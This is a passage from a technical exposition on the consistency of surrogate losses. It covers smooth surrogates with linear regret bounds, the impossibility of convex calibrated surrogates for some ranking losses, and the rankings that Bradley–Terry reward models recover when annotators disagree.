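This *max-min-margin* loss is consistent for every finite task loss, but evaluating it requires a nested optimisation, and with two labels it no longer reduces to the ordinary SVM. Nowak-Vila and colleagues propose an intermediate version that keeps a single maximum and restricts it to distributions for which $y$ is an optimal prediction. This version is consistent for the right-or-wrong loss but still not for squared distance.

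### Smooth surrogates with linear rates

The calibration functions of the logistic and quadratic surrogates grow like $\varepsilon^2$ near zero, so the task excess shrinks only like the square root of the surrogate excess. The hinge loss does better because its calibration function on two labels is $H(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon$. At a 51/49 split, for example, its minimum lies 0.02 below its value at a score of zero, compared with 0.0002 for the logistic loss. But the hinge loss has a kink, which slows gradient methods. The error of plain gradient descent after $N$ steps falls like $1/N$ for smooth convex losses, while the guarantee for losses with kinks is only $1/\sqrt{N}$.

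*Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a convex surrogate can be smooth and still have a linear regret bound. The two properties had long seemed incompatible. The paper cites several results that suggested this, including Frongillo and Waggoner's proof that a square-root bound is unavoidable for surrogates that are locally smooth and strongly convex. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards at some minimum rate. A loss can be smooth without being strongly convex, so the proof doesn't rule out a linear bound for all smooth losses.

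With two labels, let the surrogate be a straight line of slope −1 for margins between −1 and 1, joined to a smooth tail on the right. If $p > 1/2$ is the probability of the label $+1$, the conditional surrogate risk falls by exactly $2p - 1$ as the score goes from 0 to 1. Predicting the wrong sign raises the conditional 0–1 risk by the same amount, so $H(\varepsilon) \ge \varepsilon$, as for the hinge loss, but without the hinge's kink.

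Cao and colleagues achieve the same for every finite task loss. They start from a Fenchel–Young loss, a type of surrogate that one generates from a convex function of the label probabilities; negative entropy, for instance, generates the log loss. To this function they add the negative of the lowest expected task cost, so that the surrogate carries the structure of the task. Evaluating the new loss involves finding weights $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ on the $N$ possible predictions, and the decoder outputs the prediction with the largest weight. The surrogate excess then splits into two parts:

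$$\delta_\Phi = (\text{a non-negative term}) + \sum_{t=1}^{N} \pi_t \cdot (\text{task excess of prediction } t).$$

The weights sum to one, so the largest is at least $1/N$, and the task excess of the decoded prediction is at most $N$ times the surrogate excess. This bound is linear, but its constant $N$ is about a million for 20 yes/no labels. Cao and colleagues therefore use Carathéodory's theorem from convex geometry to pick weights that are non-zero on at most $d + 1$ predictions, where $d$ is the dimension of the space that the embedded task losses span. For the Hamming loss on 20 labels, this reduces the constant to 21. Unlike the hinge loss, their surrogate also lets one recover the label averages $\mu$ from the minimising scores.

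The weak point is the inner optimisation, which takes little more than a sort for ordinary classification with $k$ classes but requires solving a larger problem at each training step on structured outputs. Mohri and Zhong criticise the approach on this ground and propose a closed-form alternative. They apply the straight-line-plus-tail loss to the score difference of every pair of outputs and add up the results, weighting each output by its similarity to the true one. They prove that the task excess is at most the excess of this surrogate, and their bound also has a version for restricted model classes.

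The constant of 1 is a weaker guarantee than it seems because the loss is a sum over about $k^2$ pairs. With 20 yes/no labels, the sum has about a trillion terms, and averaging them to bring the loss back to a scale of 1 would multiply the constant by a trillion. Mohri and Zhong avoid computing the sum by sampling pairs, and they prove that the noise of a sampled gradient does not depend on the number of outputs. But that proof treats the gradient as an average over outputs, while the consistency bound applies to the full sum. Together, the two results do not yet show that 20 labels can be learned from a modest amount of data.

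Their experiments do show a speedup. On a grammatical tagging task with the tag set artificially enlarged to 4,000, a network trained with their loss reached 83% accuracy in 4.5 seconds, while the same network with a conditional random field took 78.4 seconds. Most of the difference comes from replacing exact inference with sampling, so the comparison is little evidence of the rate at which surrogate excess turns into task excess.

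### What these results assume

Four assumptions run through the theorems above, and each is a place where a guarantee can break when the setting changes.

- **Finitely many labels and outputs.** The task loss has to fit in a table, and the step from a positive calibration function to a positive convex lower bound relies on there being finitely many labels. A real-valued score or a probability distribution is not an entry in such a table.
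- **All measurable functions.** The theorems keep this idealisation, apart from the restriction $\mathcal{F}$ on the form of the scores. The bound on training examples adds that the best score function lies within the family that the developer trains, here a kernel method.
- **A fixed data distribution.** Both risks are averages over the distribution that generated the training data. A model whose average task excess is 0.05 may lose 0.5 on a tenth of the inputs, and if those inputs later become common, the average no longer describes its performance.
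- **Exact decoding.** The theorems concern the output that truly maximises the score or minimises the estimated cost. With the Hamming loss this is a matter of taking signs. For other losses the search can be NP-hard, and an approximate search adds an error that the calibration function does not include.

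## Rankings as outputs: which losses admit a consistent surrogate

A ranking of $m$ items is one of $m!$ possible outputs, so the theory of finite outputs applies to it. A model with a free score for every ordering could use the quadratic surrogate and be consistent for any ranking loss. But there are soon too many orderings to score, so search engines, recommender systems and reward models use one score per item, and the decoder sorts the items by score. Under this restriction, least squares is still consistent for some popular ranking losses, but for others no convex surrogate is consistent.

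### Losses that sorting can solve

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is a standard quality measure for search results. It gives each item a gain that grows with its relevance and divides the gain by a discount that grows with its position. If item $i$ has relevance $y_i$ and position $\pi(i)$, then

$$\mathrm{DCG}(\pi, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{2^{y_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\pi(i))}.$$

Higher DCG is better, so the task loss is minus the DCG. When raters disagree about relevance, averaging over them changes only the gains in the numerators. If an item sits directly above another with a higher expected gain, swapping the two raises the expected DCG. The best ranking therefore sorts the items by expected gain, which least-squares regression on the gains learns.

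Evaluators often divide DCG by the highest value possible for the same relevance labels, which gives normalised DCG. Normalising changes the regression target. Suppose 30% of users find page A excellent (relevance 3, gain 7) and page B irrelevant, while 70% find B slightly useful (relevance 1, gain 1) and A irrelevant. The expected gains are 2.1 for A and 0.7 for B, so A should come first under plain DCG. After normalisation, each user's preferred page counts as 1, so the expectations become 0.3 and 0.7 and B should come first. Duchi and colleagues show that a surrogate is Fisher consistent for normalised DCG exactly when minimising it orders the items by these normalised expectations. Regression on the normalised gains meets this condition, but regression on the raw gains does not.

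Calauzènes and Usunier (2020), in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility*, call such a regression target the item's *utility* and list several other losses that have one. For precision at $K$, the share of relevant items among the top $K$, the utility is the relevance label. For Spearman's rank correlation, which penalises the squared distance between an item's predicted and true positions, sorting by average position is optimal.

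### Counting misordered pairs

Preference data usually contain comparisons instead of relevance labels, and the natural task loss is *pairwise disagreement*, which adds up the expressed preferences that the ranking reverses. Let $Y_{ij} \ge 0$ be the weight of a rater's preference for item $i$ over item $j$, and let $w_{ij}$ be its average over raters. The expected cost of a ranking $\pi$ is

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[\pi(i) > \pi(j)],$$

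where position 1 is the top of the list.

Finding the ranking with the lowest expected loss is NP-hard even when the weights are known. Duchi and colleagues prove this by a reduction from the feedback arc set problem, which asks for the smallest set of edges whose removal leaves a directed graph without cycles. If each rater expresses a single preference, drawn at random from the edges of any directed graph, a ranking's expected loss is proportional to the number of edges that point backwards in it. The ranking with the lowest expected loss therefore solves the feedback arc set problem for that graph. Polynomial time is usually enough to minimise a convex function to high accuracy, so a tractable convex surrogate on item scores that was consistent for pairwise disagreement would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, which few computer scientists believe is possible.

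This argument applies to long lists and relies on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2012), in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, removed both limitations. They used a counterexample with only three items to prove that no convex function of the item scores is calibrated for pairwise disagreement.

### A preference cycle

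In that counterexample, a quarter of the raters rank three items in the order 1, 2, 3. The other three quarters say only that they prefer item 3 to item 1. The average weights are therefore 0.25 for 1 over 2, for 2 over 3 and for 1 over 3, and 0.75 for 3 over 1. On balance, raters prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, which is a cycle. Every order reverses some of these preferences:

| Order | 1,2,3 | 2,1,3 | 2,3,1 | 3,2,1 | 3,1,2 | 1,3,2 |
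|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The best orders are 2,3,1 and 3,1,2, each with a loss of 0.50. For example, 2,3,1 reverses only the preferences for 1 over 2 and for 1 over 3.

Now fit one score per item with the logistic surrogate, which is the Bradley–Terry loss for training reward models. With $\phi$ as the logistic loss, the conditional surrogate risk is

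$$0.25\,[\phi(s_1-s_2)+\phi(s_2-s_3)+\phi(s_1-s_3)] + 0.75\,\phi(s_3-s_1).$$

For any fixed value of $s_1 - s_3$, convexity makes it best to place $s_2$ halfway between the other two scores. Write $d$ for the common gap $s_1-s_2 = s_2-s_3$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$0.5\,\sigma(d) + 2\,\sigma(2d) = 1,$$

with the solution $d \approx -0.226$. The scores are about −0.23, 0 and 0.23, and sorting them gives 3,2,1. This order costs 0.75, half as much again as the best orders.

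The logistic surrogate is at its exact minimum here, so more data or longer training would not help. The calibration function satisfies $H(0.25) = 0$, so no level of surrogate accuracy rules out a task excess of 0.25.

### Why convexity is the obstacle

The failure occurs because averaging the scores of two best orders can give a worse order. The scores (−1, 1, 0) sort to 2,3,1 and the scores (0, −1, 1) sort to 3,1,2, which are both best orders. Their midpoint, (−0.5, 0, 0.5), sorts to 3,2,1, which is worse. A convex surrogate that is close to its minimum at both score vectors is also close to its minimum everywhere on the line segment between them, including at scores that decode to the worse order.

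Calauzènes and colleagues show that a calibrated surrogate must favour both of the best orders, 2,3,1 and 3,1,2. Adding a few raters who put item 2 above both others makes 2,3,1 the only best order, while adding a few who put item 3 above both others instead makes 3,1,2 the only best order. Minimising a calibrated surrogate must yield the right order in each case, however few raters are added. Adding so few raters changes the surrogate's expected value at any given scores only slightly, so both orders must already have been attainable at near-minimal surrogate risk.

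The rest of the proof follows from continuity. One best order puts item 2 above item 3 and the other puts it below, so the two items tie somewhere between any pair of score vectors that give these orders. At that tie, sorting can put items 2 and 3 in either order, with item 1 above both or below both, and one of the resulting orders is always suboptimal. The counterexample also works for any share of "3 over 1" raters between two thirds and one.

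Two measures from web search fail for the same reason. *Expected reciprocal rank* models a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfying page, and it averages the reciprocal of that page's position. Suppose 60% of the people who search for "jaguar" want the animal and 40% want the car. Two pages are about the animal and one is about the car, and a relevant page satisfies its reader half the time. The expected reciprocal rank is 0.450 with the car page in the middle, 0.442 with it at the bottom and 0.400 with it at the top.

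The best list thus separates the two animal pages, which are equally relevant to every user. If a convex surrogate treats these pages alike, swapping their scores does not change its expected value. Averaging a minimiser with its swapped version therefore gives another minimiser, in which the two pages have equal scores. Sorting by these scores cannot guarantee the diverse list, because it puts the two pages next to each other unless all three pages tie.

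*Average precision*, the third measure that Calauzènes and colleagues rule out, favours grouping. For each relevant page, it takes the share of pages at or above that position that are relevant, then averages these shares. If 5 in 13 users want the car, the list's average precision across users is 0.744 with the car page at the top or bottom, but only 0.705 with it in the middle. Changing the car page's score to move it from one end to the other takes it through the middle. For this group of users, the two best lists tie only at exactly 5 in 13, whereas the other two counterexamples cover ranges of proportions.

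These results apply to many commonly used methods, including support vector machines designed for average precision. Calauzènes and colleagues note that most participants in the Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge trained on convex surrogates that are not calibrated for expected reciprocal rank, the challenge's official measure. The results don't show how much ranking quality is lost as a consequence. In the "jaguar" example, the best list is only about 2% better than the grouped one.

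### Failure without a cycle

Duchi and colleagues define a strong condition, called *low noise*, on how well raters' preferences fit together. The net preference for a pair is the larger of its two opposing weights minus the smaller. The condition requires that whenever $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$ on balance, the net preference for $i$ over $k$ is at least the sum of the net preferences for $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$. This rules out cycles and makes the best order easy to find.

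They proved that common surrogates are still inconsistent. Their theorem covers every loss that sums terms $h(Y_{ij})\,\phi(s_i - s_j)$, where $\phi$ is convex and $h(0)=0$. Another theorem covers losses that use a larger margin for stronger preferences.

For example, suppose the average weights are 0.1 for 1 over 2, 1 for 2 over 3, 11.1 for 1 over 3 and 10 for 3 over 1. The net preferences are 0.1, 1 and 1.1. They all agree with the order 1,2,3, and the third is the sum of the first two, so the low-noise condition holds. The order 1,2,3 has the lowest loss, 10, because it reverses only the preference for 3 over 1.

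The logistic surrogate risk is

$$0.1\,\phi(s_1-s_2)+\phi(s_2-s_3)+11.1\,\phi(s_1-s_3)+10\,\phi(s_3-s_1).$$

Fixing $s_3 = 0$, the minimum is at $s_1 \approx 0.12$ and $s_2 \approx 2.31$. Sorting gives 2,1,3, which costs 10.1.

The many comparisons between items 1 and 3 nearly balance, which keeps their scores close together. Item 2 then has to go above both or below both. The preference for 2 over 3 pushes item 2 up, and it has ten times the weight of the preference for 1 over 2, which pushes item 2 down. So item 2 ends up on top, although no rater prefers it to item 1.

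Replacing the logistic loss with another convex $\phi$ does not help. Suppose the surrogate did have its minimum at scores in the right order, and write $q_{ij}$ for the downward slope of $\phi$ at $s_i - s_j$. The forces on items 2 and 1 must balance, so

$$0.1\,q_{12} = q_{23}, \qquad 0.1\,q_{12} + 11.1\,q_{13} = 10\,q_{31}.$$

A convex loss that is decreasing at zero is steeper for a misordered pair than for a correctly ordered one, so $q_{31} \ge q_{12}$. The balance for item 1 then gives $q_{13} \ge 0.89\,q_{12}$. But $s_1 - s_3$ is larger than $s_2 - s_3$, so convexity also requires $q_{13} \le q_{23} = 0.1\,q_{12}$, which contradicts the previous bound.

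The error is small here, since 10.1 is only 1% worse than 10. The example also depends on very uneven data, in which 211 of 222 comparisons would be between items 1 and 3 and only one between items 1 and 2. It proves that the guarantee fails, but not that pairwise losses usually produce bad rankings.

### Which ranking losses have a utility

Calauzènes and Usunier proved that **if any convex surrogate on item scores is consistent for a ranking loss, then least squares on a suitable utility is consistent for it too**. This had been unclear for several years. More sophisticated convex losses may need less data, but with unlimited data they solve no additional ranking tasks. The theorem assumes that for every item there is some feedback under which moving that item up always improves the ranking. An extension covers measures that depend only on the top of the list.

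A loss has a utility if and only if its set of best rankings is always *connected*. This means you can turn any best ranking into any other by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, without passing through a worse ranking. In the cost table for the cycle, neighbouring columns differ by one such swap, as do the first and last columns. The two best orders, 2,3,1 and 3,1,2, have only worse neighbours, so the set is disconnected and pairwise disagreement has no utility.

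When a utility does exist, there is a formula for it:

$$u_i(y) = -\sum_{\pi:\,\pi(i)=1} L(\pi, y),$$

which is minus the total loss over all rankings that put item $i$ first. One can apply the formula to pairwise disagreement to see what goes wrong. In the rankings with $i$ on top, every preference against $i$ counts as an error, no preference for $i$ does, and each preference between two other items is an error half the time. Up to scaling and a term that is the same for all items, this leaves

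$$u_i = \sum_{j \ne i} (Y_{ij} - Y_{ji}),$$

or the item's wins minus its losses. This is closely related to the Borda count, a voting rule. For the cycle the expected values are −0.25, 0 and 0.25, which sort to the same bad order 3,2,1 as the logistic scores.

Least squares on wins minus losses can still be consistent for pairwise disagreement. *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Low-Rank Loss Matrices* (Ramaswamy, Agarwal and Tewari, 2013) shows that it is consistent as long as the expected values put every pair in the order that raters prefer on balance. The low-noise condition ensures this. In the low-noise example the values are 1.2, 0.9 and −2.1, so least squares finds the best order where the logistic surrogate fails. But having no cycles is not enough. Without the comparisons between items 1 and 3 in that example, the values become 0.1, 0.9 and −1, and sorting puts item 2 above item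 1 even though raters prefer item 1 on balance.

Losses without a utility are also a problem for non-convex surrogates. In the table, the order 1,2,3 has a loss of 0.75, and swapping either pair of adjacent items raises it to 1.00. A search that makes only such swaps and accepts only improvements would stop there, although better orders exist. Calauzènes and Usunier prove that these suboptimal local minima exist exactly when a ranking loss has no utility. For expected reciprocal rank with eight items, nearly 70% of the distributions they sampled at random had more than one local minimum, and some had as many as 23.

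They study one non-convex surrogate that is consistent for every ranking loss. It adds random noise to the scores before sorting and takes the expected task loss. With noise from the Gumbel distribution, item $j$ lands above item $i$ with probability $\sigma(s_j - s_i)$, so for the cycle the surrogate risk with equal gaps $d$ is

$$0.5\,\sigma(-d) + 0.25 + 0.5\,\sigma(2d).$$

Suppose training starts from the scores 4, 2 and 0, where $d = 2$ and the risk is about 0.80. Gradient descent then pushes the scores further apart, and the risk falls towards 0.75, the cost of the order 1,2,3. To reach a cost of 0.50, the scores would first have to cross a ridge where the risk is about 0.825. If all scores start close to zero, they don't have to cross the ridge. Calauzènes and Usunier likewise found that small initial scores worked best, though some of their runs with small initial scores still ended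 in a bad local minimum.

The best scores may also have to be discontinuous in the input $x$, even when the raters' preferences change smoothly. Suppose a few extra raters put item 2 first when $x$ is negative, a few put item 3 first when $x$ is positive, and their share shrinks to zero as $x$ approaches 0, leaving only the original cycle. The best order is 2,3,1 for negative $x$ and 3,1,2 for positive $x$. A continuous scoring function that sorts correctly on both sides must give all three items the same score at $x = 0$, where breaking ties at random gives an average loss of 0.75. So no continuous function is optimal at every input.

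This matters for training because models with bounded slopes can only approximate a jump. For any consistent surrogate that is bounded and has bounded slope, Calauzènes and Usunier construct a smooth data distribution on which scoring functions of slope at most $\lambda$ have surrogate excess risk of at least order $1/\lambda$. Losses with a utility avoid this problem because expected utilities change as smoothly as the label probabilities.

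### Combining preferences before fitting

One way to regain consistency is to combine the judgements of many raters before computing the surrogate. Duchi and colleagues average the preference weights for each query and then penalise only the net preferences:

$$\sum_{i,j} \max(w_{ij} - w_{ji},\, 0)\;\phi(s_i - s_j).$$

If $\phi$ is convex and non-increasing with a negative slope at zero, this surrogate is provably consistent for pairwise disagreement whenever the average preferences contain no cycle, even without a low-noise assumption.

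In the low-noise example, subtraction leaves weights of 0.1 for 1 over 2, 1 for 2 over 3 and 1.1 for 1 over 3. The 10 units of preference for 3 over 1 have cancelled, so they no longer keep the scores of items 1 and 3 close. With the logistic $\phi$, the loss approaches zero as the scores spread out in the order 1, 2, 3. Any scores that place item 2 at or above item 1 give a loss of at least $0.1 \ln 2$, or about 0.07.

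The order of operations matters because the maximum is not linear. Subtracting opposing preferences for each rater separately changes nothing, since a rater who prefers 3 to 1 has no opposing preference to subtract. For the cycle, subtraction leaves weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which still form a cycle. The logistic surrogate again gives 3,2,1, with gaps of about 0.42 instead of 0.23.

In practice, queries have too few raters for the averages to be known exactly. Duchi and colleagues therefore compute the surrogate on groups of $k$ judgements about the same query and average over the groups. For a fixed model class, their convergence theorem allows $k$ to grow with the number of judgements $n$, but more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$.

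An experiment tested this approach on data from the Bing search engine, with about 100 results per query and a linear scoring model. It used the Bradley–Terry model to generate between 200,000 and 1.6 million comparisons from known relevance scores, and measured performance by normalised DCG. With small groups (small $k$), the ordinary pairwise logistic loss did better than regression on the combined scores. Regression did better with larger groups, and its advantage was clearer with more data. The simulated raters had consistent preferences by construction, so the experiment does not show how the method handles cycles.

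Combining judgements requires several judgements of the same query, so it doesn't help with a prompt that only one rater has seen. It can also change the task. Pairwise disagreement is linear in the preference weights, so a ranking's loss on the averaged preferences equals its average loss over raters. Expected reciprocal rank is not linear, so the two can differ.

In the "jaguar" example, each animal page satisfies 30% of all users and the car page satisfies 20%. Duchi and colleagues prove that sorting by such probabilities is optimal for expected reciprocal rank if pages satisfy users independently of one another. Sorting puts both animal pages first, which scores 0.442 with the actual users, while the diverse list scores 0.450. The diverse list is better because the same people want both animal pages, which the averages don't show.

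### One number per pair

The other way out is to give up the restriction to one score per item. Ramaswamy and colleagues fit a number $u_{ij}$ to each ordered pair by least squares,

$$\Phi(u, Y) = \sum_{i \ne j} (u_{ij} - Y_{ij})^2,$$

and let the decoder choose the ranking with the lowest estimated cost,

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_\pi \sum_{i \ne j} u_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[\pi(i) > \pi(j)].$$

This is a loss embedding of the kind described for structured outputs, with the preference weights as the coordinates. The minimiser is $u_{ij} = w_{ij}$, so the method is consistent for every distribution, including those with cycles. In the cyclic example, the decoder receives the true weights and picks 2,3,1 or 3,1,2. The method doesn't need repeated judgements of the same query, because least squares already averages over raters.

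The method also works with losses other than squared error. *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for the Multi-Label F-Measure* (2020) restates the result for a family of two-label losses whose minimisers reveal the true probability, including the logistic loss. If each rater either expresses a preference or does not, fitting each pair's probability with the logistic loss is therefore consistent. The earlier failures of the logistic surrogate came from forcing all the pairs to share $m$ scores.

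Ramaswamy and Agarwal show that a consistent convex surrogate for pairwise disagreement over $m$ items needs at least $m(m-1)/2 - 2$ numbers, whatever the decoder. That is 43 numbers for ten items and 4,948 for a hundred. Average precision has nearly the same lower bound, while normalised DCG needs at most $m$ numbers.

The computational difficulty has now moved from training to decoding. Fitting the pair numbers is an ordinary convex problem, but finding the ranking with the lowest loss is again the feedback arc set problem, now with weighted edges. This hardly matters for short lists, because a computer can check every order. The nine responses that an InstructGPT rater might rank have 362,880 possible orders, but a hundred search results have far too many to check.

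For longer lists, Ramaswamy and colleagues propose a fast decoder. It draws an edge for each net preference $u_{ij} - u_{ji}$, then deletes edges, weakest first, until no cycles remain. Any order that agrees with the remaining edges is a valid output. They prove that this decoder is consistent whenever the average preferences contain no cycle.

In the three-item cycle, the fast decoder also finds a best order, although the theorem does not cover that case. With four items, it can fail. Suppose the net preferences are 3 for A over B, and 2 each for B over C, C over A, B over D and D over A. The order B, C, D, A reverses only the preference for A over B, which has weight 3. The fast decoder deletes weaker edges first and keeps A above B, so it must reverse a preference of weight 2 in each of the two cycles, for a total of at least 4.

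The methods compare as follows on the two three-item examples:

| Method | Numbers to fit | Cycle (best: 2,3,1 or 3,1,2) | Low-noise example (best: 1,2,3) | Consistent for pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss on each comparison | $m$ | 3,2,1 | 2,1,3 | Not even under low noise |
| Least squares on wins minus losses | $m$ | 3,2,1 | 1,2,3 | If expected values order every pair correctly |
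| Logistic loss on net preferences | $m$ | 3,2,1 | 1,2,3 | If there are no cycles |
| One number per pair, fast decoder | $m(m-1)$ | 2,3,1 or 3,1,2 | 1,2,3 | If there are no cycles |
| One number per pair, exact decoder | $m(m-1)$ | 2,3,1 or 3,1,2 | 1,2,3 | Always, but NP-hard to decode |

Pair numbers are suitable for ranking a fixed list, but they cannot directly replace a reward model in RLHF, because the policy is trained to maximise $r(x,y)$, which has to score each response on its own.

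## What a reward model converges to when fitted to comparisons

The impossibility theorems for pairwise disagreement leave open which scores minimize the logistic loss when each response gets a single score. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any response any score. The limit of the scores then depends on whether the annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model.

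### When the Bradley–Terry model holds

Fix one prompt. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of annotators who prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and let $\mu_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons that are between these two responses. With $\phi(m) = \ln(1+e^{-m})$, the expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{i<j} \mu_{ij}\,\big[\,p_{ij}\,\phi(r_i - r_j) + p_{ji}\,\phi(r_j - r_i)\,\big].$$

Each bracket is the two-label problem again, so it is minimised when $r_i - r_j$ equals the log-odds $\ln(p_{ij}/p_{ji})$. The scores usually cannot meet this condition for every pair, since $m$ responses have only $m$ scores but $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. But if Bradley–Terry holds, the log-odds are differences of true rewards $r^*$, so setting $r = r^*$ minimises every bracket.

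This solution is unique up to a constant added to all scores, provided the comparisons link all responses, directly or through a chain of others. Each bracket is strictly convex in the score difference, so any minimiser must match the true difference for every pair that annotators compared. Adding these differences along a chain gives the difference for any other pair. **Under Bradley–Terry, the logistic loss therefore recovers every true reward difference for any mix of pairs that links all the responses.**

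Reward differences contain more information than a ranking, and some uses of a reward model need that information. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 0.85 gives a 70/30 policy, while a gap twice as large gives 84/16. Doubling every gap leaves the order unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$. Only the order matters in best-of-$N$ sampling, where the developer generates $N$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

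When one response nearly always wins, recovering differences is also harder than recovering an order. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) proves an error bound for neural reward models that contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is a preference probability. An error of one percentage point in the probability shifts the reward difference by 0.04 at an even split, but by 0.70 when the estimate is 98% instead of 99%.

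The linking condition is also hard to meet. Estimating a separate score for each of $N$ responses from random pairs takes on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, but Sun and colleagues note that reward-model datasets often have only $N/2$, because each response appears in a single pair. Separate scores are realistic for a chatbot leaderboard, where there were 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. A reward model instead has to generalize from one text to another through their features.

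### Order consistency

Since best-of-$N$ sampling needs only the order, Sun and colleagues propose a weaker goal than recovering differences. A learned reward $\hat r$ is *order consistent* with the true reward $r$ if, for any two distinct prompt–response pairs,

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

Equivalently, $\hat r$ is a strictly increasing function of $r$. The condition also applies to pairs of responses to different prompts, whose order the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine when annotators compare only responses to the same prompt.

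Nobody observes the true order, so Sun and colleagues maximise agreement with the annotators' labels instead. They assume that one true reward exists and that annotators judge a pair correctly with a probability $\xi(\Delta r)$ between 0.5 and 1, which rises with the size of the reward difference. Their theorem gives a weak lower bound on how often the learned order is correct. For example, if the model matches 99.75% of labels and annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time on every pair, the theorem guarantees only that the model orders 75% of pairs correctly. A simpler argument gives a stronger result when data is unlimited. If annotators are right more than half the time on every pair, the true order matches the majority label on every pair, so no other order agrees with more labels.

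Sun and colleagues also test a simpler training method. It splits each comparison into two examples, one response labelled "won" and the other "lost", and trains an ordinary classifier whose log-odds serve as the reward. With unlimited data, this reward converges to the log-odds of a response's overall win rate. If there are only two responses and one is preferred 70% of the time, their rewards are 0.85 and −0.85. The difference of 1.69 is twice the true Bradley–Terry difference, but the order is correct.

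Sun and colleagues carried out more than 12,000 runs with three open language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and their fine-tuned versions. They used existing reward models in place of human annotators, and measured the quality of the response that each learned reward chose from 500. The classifiers did better overall and their performance fell less as the error rate in the labels rose towards 38%, although the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

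These results provide little evidence about whether Bradley–Terry is the right assumption. The simulated annotators' probability of error was a logistic function of the reward difference, so Bradley–Terry was correct by construction. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from finite data or from training. All the labels in a run also reflected a single underlying reward, so the experiments did not test the case where annotators have different preferences.

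### When annotators disagree

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The developer samples all three pairs equally often. No set of rewards fits these preferences:

| Comparison | Share of annotators | Share according to the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The majority order is A, B, C, so on a single scale the gap between A and C would have to be the largest. But annotators unanimously prefer B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C. This also violates Sun and colleagues' assumption that larger differences are easier to judge.

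The logistic loss has its minimum at scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. **The fitted model ranks B first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B.** To see why, set the derivative of the loss with respect to each score to zero. With equally common pairs, this gives

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij} \qquad \text{for every response } i.$$

The right-hand side is response $i$'s total wins, which is $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$ for A, $0.4 + 1 = 1.4$ for B and $0.4 + 0 = 0.4$ for C. The left-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts. If one response has a higher score than another, it also has more predicted wins, because it has a better predicted chance against every third response and a more than even chance against the other. The predicted totals equal the actual ones, so the scores rank the responses by total wins.

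*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted rewards rank responses by *Borda count* if the developer samples pairs uniformly. A response's Borda count is the average share of annotators who prefer it to another response. The result covers any *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity or whether the annotator was told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness.

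### The choice of pairs can change the winner

Under Bradley–Terry, the mix of pairs does not matter, but once annotators disagree it can decide which response comes first. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the Borda result to developers who draw both responses in a pair independently from a distribution $D$. The fitted order then follows the average win rate against an opponent drawn from $D$:

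$$\mathrm{NBC}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

They prove the result for DPO, whose implicit rewards have the same order.

In the example, let $d$ be the share of sampled responses that are C. B's average win rate exceeds A's by $0.4d - 0.1(1-d)$, so B comes first if $d$ is above 20% and A comes first if it is below. Every annotator prefers B to C, but the frequency of C in the data still determines whether A or B comes first, because B beats C more often than A does.

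Much smaller changes can matter when responses are nearly tied. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, there are two equally common types of user. One type assigns three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns them 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% moves the first response above the second, although the second has the higher average reward. The example assumes unlimited data on every pair, so collecting more would not help.

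A developer can use this sensitivity to test whether a single Bradley–Terry scale describes the annotators, by reweighting the pairs and refitting the reward model. If the order changes by more than sampling noise explains, such a scale does not describe them.

### Whether B is the wrong answer

Whether the logistic loss is inconsistent depends on the task loss. If the task loss is pairwise disagreement, ranking B first is wrong, because the order A, B, C has an expected loss of 0.8, while the fitted order B, A, C has an expected loss of 1.0. These preferences contain no cycle, so the method of Duchi and colleagues, which subtracts opposing preferences before fitting, would find the best order.

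If the developer measures success by Spearman's rank correlation, B should be ranked first. Sorting by average position is optimal for this measure, and the average positions are 1.6 for B, 1.8 for A and 2.6 for C. When annotators have complete rankings and the pairs are equally common, sorting by average position always gives the same order as sorting by total wins, so the logistic loss is consistent for Spearman's correlation.

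A developer might instead want the response with the highest average benefit. Suppose every annotator's favourite is worth 1 to them and their least favourite 0, and the 60% who prefer A value B at $u$. The average benefit is 0.6 for A and $0.4 + 0.6u$ for B, so B is better if $u$ is above one third. If annotators report only which response they prefer, the comparisons are the same for every $u$ between 0 and 1, so the developer cannot tell from them which response is better.

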